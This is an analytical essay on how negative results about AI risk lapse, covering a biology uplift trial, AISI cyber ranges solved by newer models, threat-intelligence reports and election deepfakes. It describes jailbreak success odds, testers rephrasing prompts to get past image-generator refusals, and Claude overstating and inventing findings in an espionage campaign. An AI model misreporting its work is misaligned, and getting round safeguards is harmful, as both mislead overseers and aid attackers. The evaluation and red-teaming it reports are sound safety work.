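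The reanalysis casts strong doubt on the idea that hands-on skill was the only barrier, because almost twice as many people failed with an unworkable plan as with a workable one. The result for growing cells also counts against this idea. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be difficult because people usually learn it from an experienced colleague, yet 55% of the internet group managed it without one. Many beginners can evidently learn some skills that specialists regard as hard to learn from written or recorded instructions.

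There is also good evidence that practical skill mattered. Seventeen people had a workable plan for assembling DNA but failed, more than the number who succeeded. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less confident that chatbots were helping them, while people without AI became more confident that chatbots would have helped.

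Models of the same generation gave large gains in Zhang and colleagues' study, which involved no laboratory work. But participants in that study received clearly stated questions, while the people in the laboratory had to decide what to ask. Much of the difference in results could therefore have arisen before the laboratory work began, so the contrast may not be evidence for the hands-on explanation.

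A third possible cause is that people used the models poorly, which would explain why models did better alone than with novices in Zhang and colleagues' study. In the laboratory trial, however, people who used chatbots more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone may not be enough. Better models can work from less precise questions, so they could reduce the problem of poor use even if users don't become more skilled.

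The evidence fits a mixture of causes, of which the models' errors are the most likely to have changed since 2025. The trial is still good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices a very large advantage. It is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because newer models have already removed one of the obstacles that contributed to the result.

### What a repeat trial would decide

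If hands-on skill is the main barrier, a repeat with 2026 models should produce many more workable plans but few extra successes. If the old models were the main problem, workable plans and successes should both rise. The repeat would therefore need to record what people planned as well as whether they finished. It could also give a third group a correct plan from the start. That group's success rate would measure the practical barrier directly, whereas people who find a good plan themselves may be more skilled than those who don't.

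A repeat of the same size could easily miss a substantial improvement. Suppose newer models gave a workable plan to all 60 people who requested materials, and 41% of them succeeded. About 25 of the 77 people would then complete the DNA task, or 32% instead of 16%. If the rate for all three core tasks rose in the same proportion, it would reach about 11%. A trial would need more than 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 11% and the internet group's 6.6%. It would need about 120 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference between 32% and 18% on the DNA task alone.

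The individual tasks are therefore a better place to look for a change than the headline result. Another trial could find "no significant difference" on the core tasks even if AI had doubled the success rate, so that finding would not settle the argument. METR notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. Researchers could then compare a mid-2025 model with a current one in the same trial, if the old model is still available. This would separate progress in the models from differences in participants and laboratories between trials.

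Even a clear answer would apply only to novices doing established tasks. METR considers it substantially harder to test whether AI helps teams of experts with new designs. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, it is less obvious what counts as success in new research, and the work needs stricter oversight because the results might be dangerous.

### Newer tests and a higher threshold

Between large trials, developers still depend on written tests, many of which have become too easy. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report published in August, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to find which tasks are still useful. This statistical method estimates, from the pattern of right and wrong answers, how difficult each task is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Many tasks are no longer informative, but a harder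 set still distinguishes between models.

A low score on that harder set is more informative than a low total score, which can depend heavily on which easy tasks a test includes. But Ellison and colleagues also found that models' recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. Negative results are therefore likely to go out of date soonest on the tasks that can still support them.

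In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's lower threshold, which concerns chemical and biological weapons that are not novel. In November, it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic therefore still relies on a finding of inability for novel weapons, but has to rely on safeguards for known ones.

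Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His doubt matters most for the safety buffer, which gives a warning only if ability rises gradually. If one new model passes both the alarm level and the dangerous level at once, the previous model's failures will have given no warning, and the developer will find out only if it tests the new model thoroughly before release.

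## Cyber security: tests that models failed and then passed

Repeating the 2025 laboratory trial could take more than a year, but cyber security testers can give each new model the same simulated attack within days of receiving it. They can therefore often name the last model that failed and the first that succeeded. AISI has published results for three cyber ranges, and AI models have now solved all three.

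### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Until April 2026, no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). That month, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* adds that Mythos Preview got through 22 steps on average, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got through 16. Opus 4.6, the last leading model to fail, was released in February, about two months before the claim that no model could complete the attack became false.

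Opus 4.6's failure was already little reassurance, because the model got halfway through the attack on average. Reporting only that no model had finished would have left out this average, which was the best sign that one soon might.

AISI wrote of the April result only that Mythos Preview was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once an attacker had access to the network. Readers could still reasonably believe that the model could not successfully attack a well-defended company, since nobody had shown otherwise.

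The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment in a factory or power station. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that no earlier model had completed it, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed. After its April report, AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, up from three. A user who knew only the name "Mythos Preview" could not have told whether the earlier failure still applied.

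Ten attempts are too few to show exactly how much the model improved. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still come out ahead by chance by at least this much about 18% of the time. Ten straight failures are also consistent with a success rate of 26%, and a model with that rate would succeed three or more times in its next ten attempts about half the time. So ten failures at Cooling Tower would not have ruled out the performance AISI later observed.

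### Zero Energy

AISI designed its third range, Zero Energy, to be much harder. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber security, reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route, so a model has to find its own way to the goal.

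AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

The calculation for a run of failures also applies to a run of successes. If the runs are independent, twelve successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true success rate above 78% (0.05^(1/12)). This is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve this range reliably, but little evidence of how often it would succeed on a different network.

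News reports focused mostly on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The typical cost of an attack that already worked fell by about 60%.

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts in 2026. AISI tests leading models before their release, so if it misjudged how long a test would last, people with less access should allow wide margins in their own estimates.

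GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is still a valid but limited negative result. Thesis9 notes that AISI thought the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. People could also confuse it with GPT-6.2 Sol, a newer OpenAI model that AISI did not include in this test. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models at its highest level of cyber risk, so the older Sol's failure on Zero Energy would be a poor reason to think the current Sol harmless.

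| Range | What it simulates | Last models to fail | First success | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Attack on a small, weakly defended company | Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, reported in April 2026 | About two months |
| Cooling Tower | Attack on an industrial control system | GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview | A later version of Mythos Preview | No new model name |
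| Zero Energy | Attack on a better-defended company, with no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reported on 1 December 2026 | About four months at most between models |

The intervals show how quickly a statement such as "the best models cannot complete this attack" can become false. They run from the release of a failing model to the release or first reported success of a better one, so they do not measure how long each range stayed unsolved after AISI built it.

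### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards before the test, so its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results do not describe the models with safeguards running, as they are in public use. The test measured what the models can do, but not whether they would do it for an ordinary customer.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and requires extra vetting for anyone who wants fewer restrictions. OpenAI reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if attempts were independent, a user with an 8.5% chance of success each time would have about a 50% chance of getting through at least once in eight attempts, unless OpenAI noticed and closed the account first. The company's case that its public models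 are safe now depends heavily on these protections, because it can no longer argue that the models lack the ability.

Zero Energy also had automated security controls but no security team watching the network and responding. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that the result does not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which might give an alert team time to notice and intervene, though a company with nobody on duty overnight could not count on that.

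A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details but started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold inside the company, so the test does not show that they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in its next version of the range.

Some test conditions may have made the task easier or harder than a real attack. The simulated network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access, which may have held them back. AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because a model that solves one range may be able to do considerably more.

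These tests have not yet measured whether the strongest models can beat an alert security team or get into a well-defended network from outside, so it would be a mistake to report these as things that AI tried and failed to do.

### Three meanings of "hardened"

Much of the remaining reassurance concerns "hardened" targets, systems whose owners have taken extra steps to secure them. OpenAI also uses the word to define "Critical", its highest capability threshold for cyber security. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

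Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI first said that it "cannot rule out" that the model was at the Critical level. It later classified the model as Critical and, according to SecurityWeek, said that this required additional safeguards before release. AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support the rating because they are evidence for the second route. When OpenAI made its first statement, it had stopped relying on a negative finding but had not yet decided that the finding was wrong.

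In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra gained the highest level of control over a hardened operating system, according to SecurityWeek. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a separate evaluation, the security company Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and the model solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

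Both results can be true because the testers attacked different targets. Socket warns against mixing them. Irregular's result remains good evidence about its own seven challenges, and it usefully shows that the model had limits at the time. But "GPT-6 Astra cannot attack hardened targets" was too broad a conclusion. Testers need to name the target, its defences and the starting position, since a reader may picture a bank with a full security team when the tester meant a fully updated computer.

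### What companies saw attackers do, 2024 to early 2026

Tests on cyber ranges show what a model can do when someone asks it to attack. AI companies and security researchers also report how they have seen real attackers use AI, and many of these reports include a reassuring "not yet".

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft described how five state-linked groups had used OpenAI's models. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 offered only limited, incremental help with malicious cyber tasks beyond what tools without AI could already do. The jump in GPT-4 Turbo's scores with better tools later that year showed how much such a judgement about a model's ability can depend on elicitation. Microsoft reported that it had not identified any significant attacks using the models it was monitoring, but this covered only the events the company could see.

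In an assessment that looked ahead to 2025, the NCSC similarly expected AI to make cyber attacks more frequent and more damaging, but through the "evolution and enhancement of existing tactics". In January 2025, Google's threat researchers reached much the same conclusion about attackers' use of Gemini, the company's AI model. They later wrote that the attackers had achieved "productivity gains, rather than novel capabilities".

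Ten months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported "a new operational phase of AI abuse". Google had found malicious programs that queried a language model while running. One came from APT28, a Russian government-backed group, which used it against Ukraine. Google identified that program in June 2025, five months after the January report, and described it as the first such program it had seen in live operations.

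By June, the January finding was out of date as a description of how attackers in general were using AI. But it concerned the use of Gemini, and APT28's program used Qwen, an open-weight model from China. In the same November report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected Chinese group's use of Gemini as similar to what it had found in January, so the finding could still hold for Gemini. A company knows most about how its own users behave, and attackers can switch to a model that it does not monitor.

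Google also reported a failure in November. PROMPTFLUX, a program meant to rewrite itself with AI to avoid detection, showed no ability at that stage to compromise a victim's device. The researchers qualified this result well by stating that the program was still in development or testing, so readers had no reason to expect the next version to fail too.

That same month, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, which Anthropic thought was still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Five months later, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones without human help. This showed that a model could finish a long attack on its own under some conditions, but it does not prove that the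 obstacle had gone, because the range differs from a real espionage campaign.

### Google's "not yet" of February 2026

In the next edition, published in February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had "not yet observed" state-backed groups or influence operators "achieving breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". In the May edition, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed someone had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

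The exploit would have let attackers skip the second step of a two-step login on a popular administration tool if they already had valid login details. They planned to use it against many targets at once. Google worked with the software's maker to stop them and thinks it may have prevented the exploit's use.

Google inferred that AI was involved mainly from the code, which contained unusually thorough explanations and an invented severity score. It was highly confident that an AI model had helped find the flaw and turn it into an exploit, though it did not think the model was Gemini. This is reasonable evidence, but a log of the attackers' conversations with a model would be stronger.

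The May finding is consistent with the February statement. Criminals were behind the exploit, while the February statement was about state-backed groups and influence operators. The February edition also mostly described activity in the last quarter of 2025. Finally, the exploit required valid login details, and attackers may never have used it, so this one case might not count as a breakthrough that fundamentally altered the threat landscape.

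However, readers could easily have misremembered the February sentence as "Google says that attackers have gained nothing new from AI", which leaves out the limits on who, when and how much. Those who did might have concluded in May that Google had been wrong, although it had never made the broader claim.

Google's statement was also worded too vaguely to be easily contradicted. The phrase "fundamentally alter the threat landscape" sets no measurable threshold, so the statement could stay technically true through a long series of serious attacks. Anthropic had published its account of the espionage campaign three months before Google's "not yet". Google may have known about the campaign and judged that it fell short of a breakthrough, or it may have been reporting only what its own researchers had observed.

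By May, the evidence about state-backed groups had changed too. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a North Korean group had used AI to build up a stock of exploits that would be impractical to manage without it, and that a suspected Chinese group had used AI agents against a Japanese technology company and a security platform in East Asia. It described a transition to the "industrial-scale application of generative models". In the ordinary sense, these are new capabilities for the two groups, although Google did not call them a breakthrough. Google's May findings had largely superseded its February statement.

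A more useful statement would have specified what observation would make it no longer true. For example, "We have not seen a state-backed group use an AI-developed zero-day exploit" is a narrower claim, but everyone can tell when it stops being true.

### The NCSC's advice on old risk analyses

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result on the day AISI published it, writing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* and fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* report the NCSC's advice that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely out of date. Organisations may therefore need to reassess risks they had accepted as manageable.

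This is an unusually clear expiry date from a government body. It applies to both the earlier evidence and the decisions based on it. A company might have decided in 2024 to keep an old server online because few attackers had the skill to exploit it. If AI has made that skill easy to obtain, the company needs to review its decision even though the server has not changed.

The cut-off is rough, however. The Last Ones was unsolved until April 2026, so an analysis from February 2026 could rest on the same outdated assumptions as one from the previous December. The advice does not imply that every analysis from 2026 is current. It would be safer for an organisation to list the AI capabilities its analysis assumed were missing and check them against the April and December results.

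In its earlier outlook to 2027, the NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences did not improve. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC now thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that do not meet government-backed security standards.

The NCSC also warned that the new result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and said such attacks would probably be detectable. Detection helps only organisations that monitor their systems and can respond in time. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable capabilities during 2027. After that, OpenAI's refusals and vetting would offer much less protection to anyone relying on restricted access to the strongest models.

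### Why attacks have lagged behind capability

For most of 2026, models improved much faster than visible harm grew. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on 22 September that software makers had since issued fixes at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, wrote on 3 November that experts still had not seen exploitation rise as fast as the number of flaws being found.

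The share of known flaws that attackers exploit could also give false reassurance while the number of known flaws is growing, because exploitation can increase even if the share stays the same. If researchers recorded 50,000 flaws in one year and 100,000 in the next, and attackers exploited 1% of each year's flaws, the number of exploited flaws would double from 500 to 1,000. The number of attacks would not necessarily double, because attackers can use one flaw against a single company or against thousands.

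The lag has several plausible explanations. The strongest models have safeguards and restricted access, and defenders have used AI to find and fix flaws before attackers reach them. Many criminals may also be doing well enough with older methods. A widely available open-weight model could quickly undermine the safeguards and access restrictions, while faster repairs might keep protecting well-run organisations even after attackers have better tools.

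Outsiders also learn about attacks late. Google identified APT28's program in June 2025 and published its finding in November. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in September 2025 and also reported it in November. If delays of two to five months are typical, the lack of a visible rise in attacks as of early November 2026 mainly reflects attacks up to the summer or early autumn, and is only weak evidence about what attackers have done with the newest models.

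The lag is also poor evidence that AI cannot break into real systems. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in through basic weaknesses, such as exposed login details, so they did not always need a sophisticated attack. These incidents were accidents during testing rather than misuse.

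Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to benefit from AI more quickly than defenders. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and a failed attempt may have few consequences. A defender's tool gets no such signal, and a wrong move can shut down the system it is meant to protect, so a person has to approve each step. This is a good argument that the gap between capability and harm will narrow, though it does not show when.

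The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in November of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Too little time has passed to count the warning as wrong, but warnings can also go out of date. If attacks have still not risen noticeably by late 2027, after open-weight models have reached the level the NCSC expects, it will be reasonable to ask whether defences have improved more than officials predicted.

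### Which claims lapsed and which held

The claims about ability on the first two ranges were out of date within months. Claims about harm have lasted longer, but this is partly because people learn of attacks late and some of the claims set no clear threshold.

| Negative claim | When it was current | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No model can complete The Last Ones | Until April 2026 | Lapsed |
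| No model can complete Cooling Tower | Until a later version of Mythos Preview | Lapsed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol cannot solve Zero Energy | December 2026 | Holds for the budget and prompts that AISI used |
| GPT-6 Astra cannot solve Irregular's seven hardest challenges | 2026 | No later success reported; does not cover other hardened targets |
| Attackers gain productivity from AI but no new capabilities | January 2025 | Lapsed for AI in general by June 2025 |
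| State-backed groups have achieved no breakthrough with AI | February 2026 | Not clearly contradicted, but too vague to test and weakened by May |
| Attacks have not risen in step with the flaws found | September 2026 | Still held in early November; likely to lag behind events |
| AI cannot beat an active security team | No test on these ranges | Unknown |

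## Synthetic media: predicted harms that did not appear

Tools that make fake images, voices and video usually work. When people report that AI failed to disrupt an election, they generally mean that the fakes existed but had little effect. This negative result differs from a model's failure to finish a simulated attack because it depends on audiences, platforms and costs as well as on the model.

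A fake changes an election only if people see it, believe it and act on it. Suppose a race has one million voters, 5% of them see a fake video, 20% of those believe it, and 2% of those change their vote. The video then changes 200 votes (1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.02). If a better model made the video convince twice as many viewers, it would change 400. If a platform instead showed the original video to half the voters, it would change 2,000. A finding that deepfakes had little effect can therefore hold through several generations of models, but it can stop being true without a new model if a platform changes what it shows people.

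### GPT-2 and "no strong evidence of misuse"

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a given text, and held back the largest version for fear of misuse. Over the next nine months it published four increasingly large versions, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and watched for misuse between releases. In its August 2019 update, OpenAI wrote that malicious use of the third version could change its plan to publish the last one.

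OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far." It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases.

The absence of cases of misuse was weak evidence that GPT-2 could not be useful for propaganda. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had already fine-tuned it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a Cornell University survey, people gave text from the largest GPT-2 model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10.

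Misuse would also have been hard to find. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of text from the largest GPT-2 model, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone. Suppose the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one message in a hundred came from GPT-2. Only about 16% of the flagged messages would be synthetic, and investigators would need other means to identify which ones.

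OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats, and it expected misuse to become more likely if the output of text generators became more reliable and coherent. This came close to specifying when its finding would stop holding, and later models met that condition within a few years. The original statement may still be true of GPT-2 itself, since anyone who wants synthetic propaganda now has much better models. But OpenAI published the parameters, which cannot be undone, partly on the basis of a finding that it had qualified with "so far".

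### The elections of 2024

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk and warned that AI was amplifying it. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the primary. The magician who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's December 2024 review of the year. PolitiFact said the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

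The best-known argument for reassurance is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They examined all 78 cases in WIRED's worldwide database of AI use in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters.

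For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a photo-editing expert. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, which found that misinformation about the US election used "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, seven times as often as AI-generated content.

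Other reviews had similar findings. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the US result, though it attributed this largely to a lack of data on how such content affects voters.

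Each of these findings has a weakness. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may be missing many entries. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, although it covered a longer period. Neither list could include fakes that circulated in private messages and went unreported. Meta's figure is a share of the items fact-checkers rated, so it does not measure how many people saw the AI items. It also omits any AI items that fact-checkers mistook for genuine or never examined.

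There is still good evidence that AI fakes did not overwhelm the 2024 elections, because journalists, platforms and researchers are unlikely to have all missed fakes on that scale. The evidence is much weaker on smaller effects, such as a one-point change in a candidate's share of the vote, which can decide a close race. Even an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small, and an election has no comparison group.

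Some press coverage omitted the limits of the evidence. Reason's headline, *AI Isn't Destabilizing Elections*, turned a review of one year's cases into a general statement in the present tense, although the article said only that fears of AI destabilizing elections "may be overblown".

### Demand as a lasting limit

Kapoor and Narayanan do not think AI disinformation will inevitably become more effective, mainly because misinformation depends on demand. People look for information that fits what they already believe, and are less sceptical of it when they find it. A crude fake is good enough for someone who wants it to be true, and even an excellent one will rarely persuade someone on the other side. Extra fakes mostly compete for the attention of the same committed partisans. The researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had argued in 2023 that demand limits misinformation more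 than supply does.

If this is right, the negative result should remain informative much longer than one about a model's abilities, because better models increase the supply and quality of fakes without making people want them more. Past alarms give the argument some support. People raised similar ones after the release of GPT-2 in 2019, before the 2020 US election, and after the release of Meta's open-weight model LLaMA in 2023, but the predicted wave of political misinformation did not appear in any of these cases. *Don't Panic Yet*, a report on generative AI and elections from the same institute, adds that alarmist discussion could itself reduce people's trust in democracy.

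The argument about cost is weaker than the one about demand, because a few hundred dollars per fake adds up when a campaign wants thousands. A thousand tailored recordings would cost $300,000 at $300 each, but only $1,000 at the $1 that the Biden recording cost. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI does not make fakes cheaper to distribute. The saving therefore matters only to a campaign that can already reach a thousand different audiences, as political parties often can.

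They also acknowledge that the demand argument fits best where voters are polarised, the race is close, and the main parties can reach voters about equally well. In a country where one side has far more money or controls the media, or in a local race where voters know little about the candidates, a fake might meet less resistance.

Deepfakes may also have effects other than persuading opponents. PolitiFact quotes the researcher Daniel Schiff, who thought that deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring hostility between parties and reinforcing false views of candidates. These effects would not necessarily change anyone's vote and could build up over years, so an election result would not reveal them.

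*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of people who make AI content for politics and people who defend against it, gives a different explanation for why there are so few deceptive deepfakes. Influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because hidden attacks carry legal and reputational risks. Social context then determines whether anyone shares the result. These limits might change faster than demand does. If courts strike down a law against deceptive fakes, or a few candidates use them without legal or reputational damage, others may follow. The study also found harmful uses that do not depend on deception, which a count of deceptive fakes would miss.

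This reassurance doesn't apply to fraud. Four of the 78 cases were financial scams using fake videos of politicians, and Kapoor and Narayanan set them aside because scams work differently. A scammer only has to convince one person for long enough to get a payment, rather than change what the public believes, and a more realistic voice can help directly with that. According to Dawn, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that later tested chatbots with CNN, had found by mid-2024 that at least six popular voice-cloning tools could easily produce convincing fakes of leading politicians. The tools could presumably imitate a relative or an employer as well.

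### The midterms of November 2026

The US midterm elections were a much harder test of the demand argument, because campaigns used AI far more than in 2024. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this total was more than 3,000 times the figure for the previous election cycle, which implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 then. Much of the money came late, since Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, had counted less than half of the total by early October. The fakes had also become harder to recognise. Americans could by then identify images from the newest generators only slightly more often than by guessing.

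AI-generated political ads had little visible effect. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90% of the AI ads, but Republicans lost heavily at every level.

This result is consistent with the demand argument, and Kapoor and Narayanan deserve some credit for a forecast that held up through two years of rapid progress. But the result is weak evidence about whether the ads worked. A party can lose for many reasons, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without AI. If the ads gained them one percentage point in a race they lost by five, the ads worked without changing the outcome. Because nearly all the ads came from one party, the effect of using AI also can't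 be separated from that party's general unpopularity.

Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try, which would be a reason to expect better results next time. Losing strategists have an obvious motive to say this, but users do get better with practice. Javaid (2026) adds in *Postmortem of AI ads* that AI companies collected data during the campaign that will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. If so, some of the campaigns' 2026 spending may not have an effect until 2028.

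Other possible harms would not appear in vote counts. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts worry voters will begin to doubt genuine material. Politicians can exploit that doubt by dismissing real but embarrassing recordings as AI-made, which researchers call the liar's dividend. In Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, says election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, and he thinks AI is part of the cause. If an official resigns after such threats, that is a loss even if no votes change.

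### Influence operations

Governments that try to sway opinion abroad have used AI for several years, and companies' reports on them have been mostly reassuring. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group found no evidence that groups using Gemini for influence operations had successfully automated a campaign. The groups used it for research, translation and writing, much as in January 2025. In May, Google again concluded that "none of these attempts have created breakthrough capabilities" for such campaigns, and said it had not identified the content they generated with Gemini in public circulation.

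According to the May report, groups were also getting better at building their own tools and using AI narration more. A pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload added fabricated audio, probably with cloned voices, to genuine videos of journalists so that the journalists appeared to deliver false messages. Google treated this as an improvement on the campaign's established tactics. So synthetic media were clearly in circulation by then, even if Google had not found any of the material made with Gemini.

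In October 2026, OpenAI reported on two operations that had achieved more. In one, Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. The researcher Darren Linvill said the copy "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish it (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). About a dozen outlets published or republished a total of nearly 100 articles (The Record, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

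The Russian operation used a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operation also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of its claims spread far enough that officials issued denials.

These cases weaken one part of the reassurance. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that distribution is the main obstacle to influence operations, but the Iranian operatives got around it by persuading real news outlets to publish their articles. AI helped by producing articles good enough to get past editors. We don't know whether readers believed them, and the operation's AI-written social media comments drew little attention. Official denials suggest that the Russian claims reached people who mattered, but a government may also deny a claim as a precaution.

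Google's May finding could still hold for Gemini, since these groups used ChatGPT. But by October at the latest, some AI propaganda had reached the public, so the finding does not apply to AI tools in general.

### Asking the tools for fakes

Journalists and watchdogs have repeatedly tried to make image generators produce political fakes. Their results show what the tools will produce, and they change quickly, sometimes toward more fakes and sometimes toward fewer.

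In early 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran 40 prompts through each of four image generators. Half of the prompts asked for images of Joe Biden or Donald Trump in compromising situations, and half for images of election fraud or voter intimidation. The testers could rephrase a prompt to get around a refusal, for example by describing a candidate instead of naming him. The resulting report, *Fake Image Factories*, states that the tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. It also states that every tool was particularly vulnerable to the prompts about voting, while only some produced fakes of the candidates.

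CCDH tested two of the tools again a few months later. TAG24's *AI tool creates deceptive Biden and Trump images* reports that Midjourney, the worst performer in the first test, failed in 40% of cases, down from 65%, and ChatGPT in only about 3%. But the second test used prompts about American and European politicians and left out the kind of prompt about voting that had caused the most failures, so Midjourney may not have improved at all. It still produced fakes in half of the tests on Biden and Trump, even though it had announced in March that it would block all images of both men.

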